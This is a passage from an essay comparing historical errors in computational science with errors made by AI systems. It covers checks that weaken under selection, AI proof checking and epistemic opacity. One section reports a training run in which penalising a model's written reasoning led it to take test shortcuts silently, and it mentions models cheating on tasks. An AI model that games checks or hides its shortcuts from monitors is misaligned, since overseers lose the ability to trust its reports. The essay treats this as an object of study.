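| Bug in the AFNI brain-imaging package | About 2000 | 2015 | About 15 years |
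| Reversed sign in the MsbA structure | 2001 | 2006 | 5 years |
| Faked structures in *Section E* | Mostly 2007 | 2010 | About 3 years |
| A-Lab compounds that were not new | 2023 | 2023 | Days |
| MatterGen's compound from 1971 | 2025 | 2026 | About a year |
| Sign error in three OpenAI papers | October 2026 | By December 2026 | Two months at most |

AI errors seem to come to light much faster, but the comparison is biased. An error made in 2025 can't yet have gone unnoticed for ten years, and the table leaves out every error that nobody has found. AI companies also publicize their results heavily, which attracts critics. Public data and quick communication probably shorten the delay, but it will take another decade to find out by how much.

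The history better supports the idea that errors surface through re-analysis. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a researcher describes comparing AI methods with the best numerical methods on equal terms and finding that whatever narrow advantage the AI had usually disappeared. Suppose an AI method takes one second, a poor numerical program takes 100 and a good one takes half a second. A paper could truthfully report that the AI was 100 times faster than the poor program, and only someone who tried the good program would notice the problem.

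### Checks will weaken as people and models optimize for them

Crystallographers discarded measurements to lower their R values, and some authors adjusted their results to avoid serious alerts. Bad results can also pass checks without anyone cheating. If a check wrongly passes 5% of bad results, someone who makes fifty independent bad attempts and keeps any that pass has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of keeping at least one. A crystallographer who needed months for each structure could not make fifty attempts, but an AI system can make them in an afternoon. The same problem arises with a P value or a set of reserved beams that someone consults repeatedly, but it hardly affects proofs checked in Lean.

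Google has described a similar problem in training AI. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. In one small training run that was not for a product, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

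If the 26% fairly measures the rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, though the number of shortcuts might have risen anyway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

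Developers may be able to make models cheat less. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). That would reduce deliberate gaming, but an honest model that makes fifty attempts still has a 92% chance of getting a bad result past the check. Of the five predictions, this one depends least on analogy, because selection causes the problem whether a person or a machine does it.

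### How AI differs from earlier programs

A classical program normally gives the same answer whenever it runs on the same machine with the same input, and so does a simulation if it starts from the same random numbers. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Turning the randomness off does not always make its answers repeatable, because the provider's computers may process a request alongside different ones each time. This can change the order in which they add numbers, which affects rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it.

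This matters less when an AI writes a script for an analysis, because the script is an ordinary program that anyone can rerun. The variation comes from which script the AI writes, as it did when agents disagreed about the same data.

Many numerical methods, including elimination, come with an error bound, but language models do not. The machine-learning theorists estimated from experience that perhaps three-quarters of their AI tools' proofs were right. Newer models may do better, but an average success rate doesn't show which proofs are wrong. If a paper relies on ten such proofs and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

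A second AI can check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 25 of 100 proofs wrong and that a checker accepts every correct proof. If the checker misses a fifth of the wrong proofs, it accepts 80 proofs, of which 5, or about 6%, are wrong. A copy of the original model might share its misconceptions and miss four-fifths of the wrong proofs. It would then accept 95 proofs, of which 20, or about 21%, are wrong. The history strongly supports this concern, most clearly in the case of the three brain-imaging packages that shared a wrong assumption.

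But AI can also check in ways that no earlier program could. Each of checkCIF's roughly 400 tests checks for a problem that somebody thought of in advance. A language model can read a whole paper, compare its methods with its conclusions and point out that a supposedly new compound looks like borax. The theorists report that major conferences are already using AI tools to check papers for errors. An AI's objection is often more useful than its approval, because a person can check a specific objection, such as a division by zero in line 12, but can judge an approval only by the AI's error rate.

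### Trusting a process nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" for computer simulations. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know every part of it that matters to whether the result is justified, and essentially opaque if human limits would prevent them from ever knowing all those parts. Solving 1,000 equations by elimination requires 667 million operations, which would take 21 years to read at one per second, so scientists were relying on opaque calculations long before AI.

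But elimination is opaque only because it has so many steps. The method fits on a page, and Wilkinson's theorem covers every step at once. A language model also performs an enormous number of simple operations, but nobody can briefly explain why they should produce a correct proof or a sensible analysis.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied to Humphreys in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argued that people can be justified in trusting a result without following the process, if they have good reason to think the process is reliable. This adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability, and AI does unevenly on them:

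- **Verification and validation.** People test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match the world. For AI this works well in formal proof and slowly in laboratory science.
- **Robustness.** The result should survive reasonable changes to the model or its settings. AI-made data analyses often fail this test.
- **A history of successes and failures.** EISPACK routines built up a record over many years, but companies replace AI models every few months.
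- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the method and the results make sense, which takes the time that AI has made scarce.

Building a record takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 1%, a tester needs to check about 300 independent results and find no errors, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If the next version behaves differently, the tester has to start again. The record also applies only to similar problems, and it is hard to say what counts as similar, which philosophers call the generality problem. A model that is reliable on standard lemmas may be unreliable on the new idea that a paper depends on.

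Durán and Formanek's argument works best when the reliable process is the check rather than the model. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof on this basis. Humphreys's concern still matters when no such check exists, or when someone wants to know why a result is true or how far it applies.

### Who will learn to check?

According to the theorists' essay, mathematicians have usually become experts by spending years as doctoral students working through technical arguments, slowly learning which approaches are promising and how to tell when an argument is going wrong. AI can do those exercises for them, but for now researchers still need that experience to find the quarter of proofs that are wrong.

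The history offers some support for this worry. David Watkin thought that crystallography students had lost basic programming skills, and Rothamsted's assistants lost their understanding of the statistics, but no one measured whether more errors got through in either case.

Some skills also disappeared without much harm. Crystallographers who have never used a Beevers–Lipson strip can still judge a map. Checking doesn't always require having done the work the traditional way, either. Mary Clem credited her skill at it to her lack of mathematical training. But crystallographers still needed knowledge of the subject, like that of the reader who recognized borax.

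The history shows that some skills matter much more than others, but not which exercises students need. The analogy is also loose because earlier programs took over the arithmetic in a student's training, while AI can choose the approach and write the argument as well. Those tasks are closer to the skills that checking requires.

The theorists suggest that junior researchers should write some papers without AI, much as children learn arithmetic without calculators, and learn to work with AI separately. They point out that after compilers arrived in the early 1960s, most programmers stopped writing machine code, but the best ones still understood it well enough to reason about whether their programs were correct. Universities would find this hard to enforce. Aiken et al. argue that researchers are currently rewarded for speed and volume, so a student who spends a year on a proof by hand may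 be competing for jobs with students who did not.
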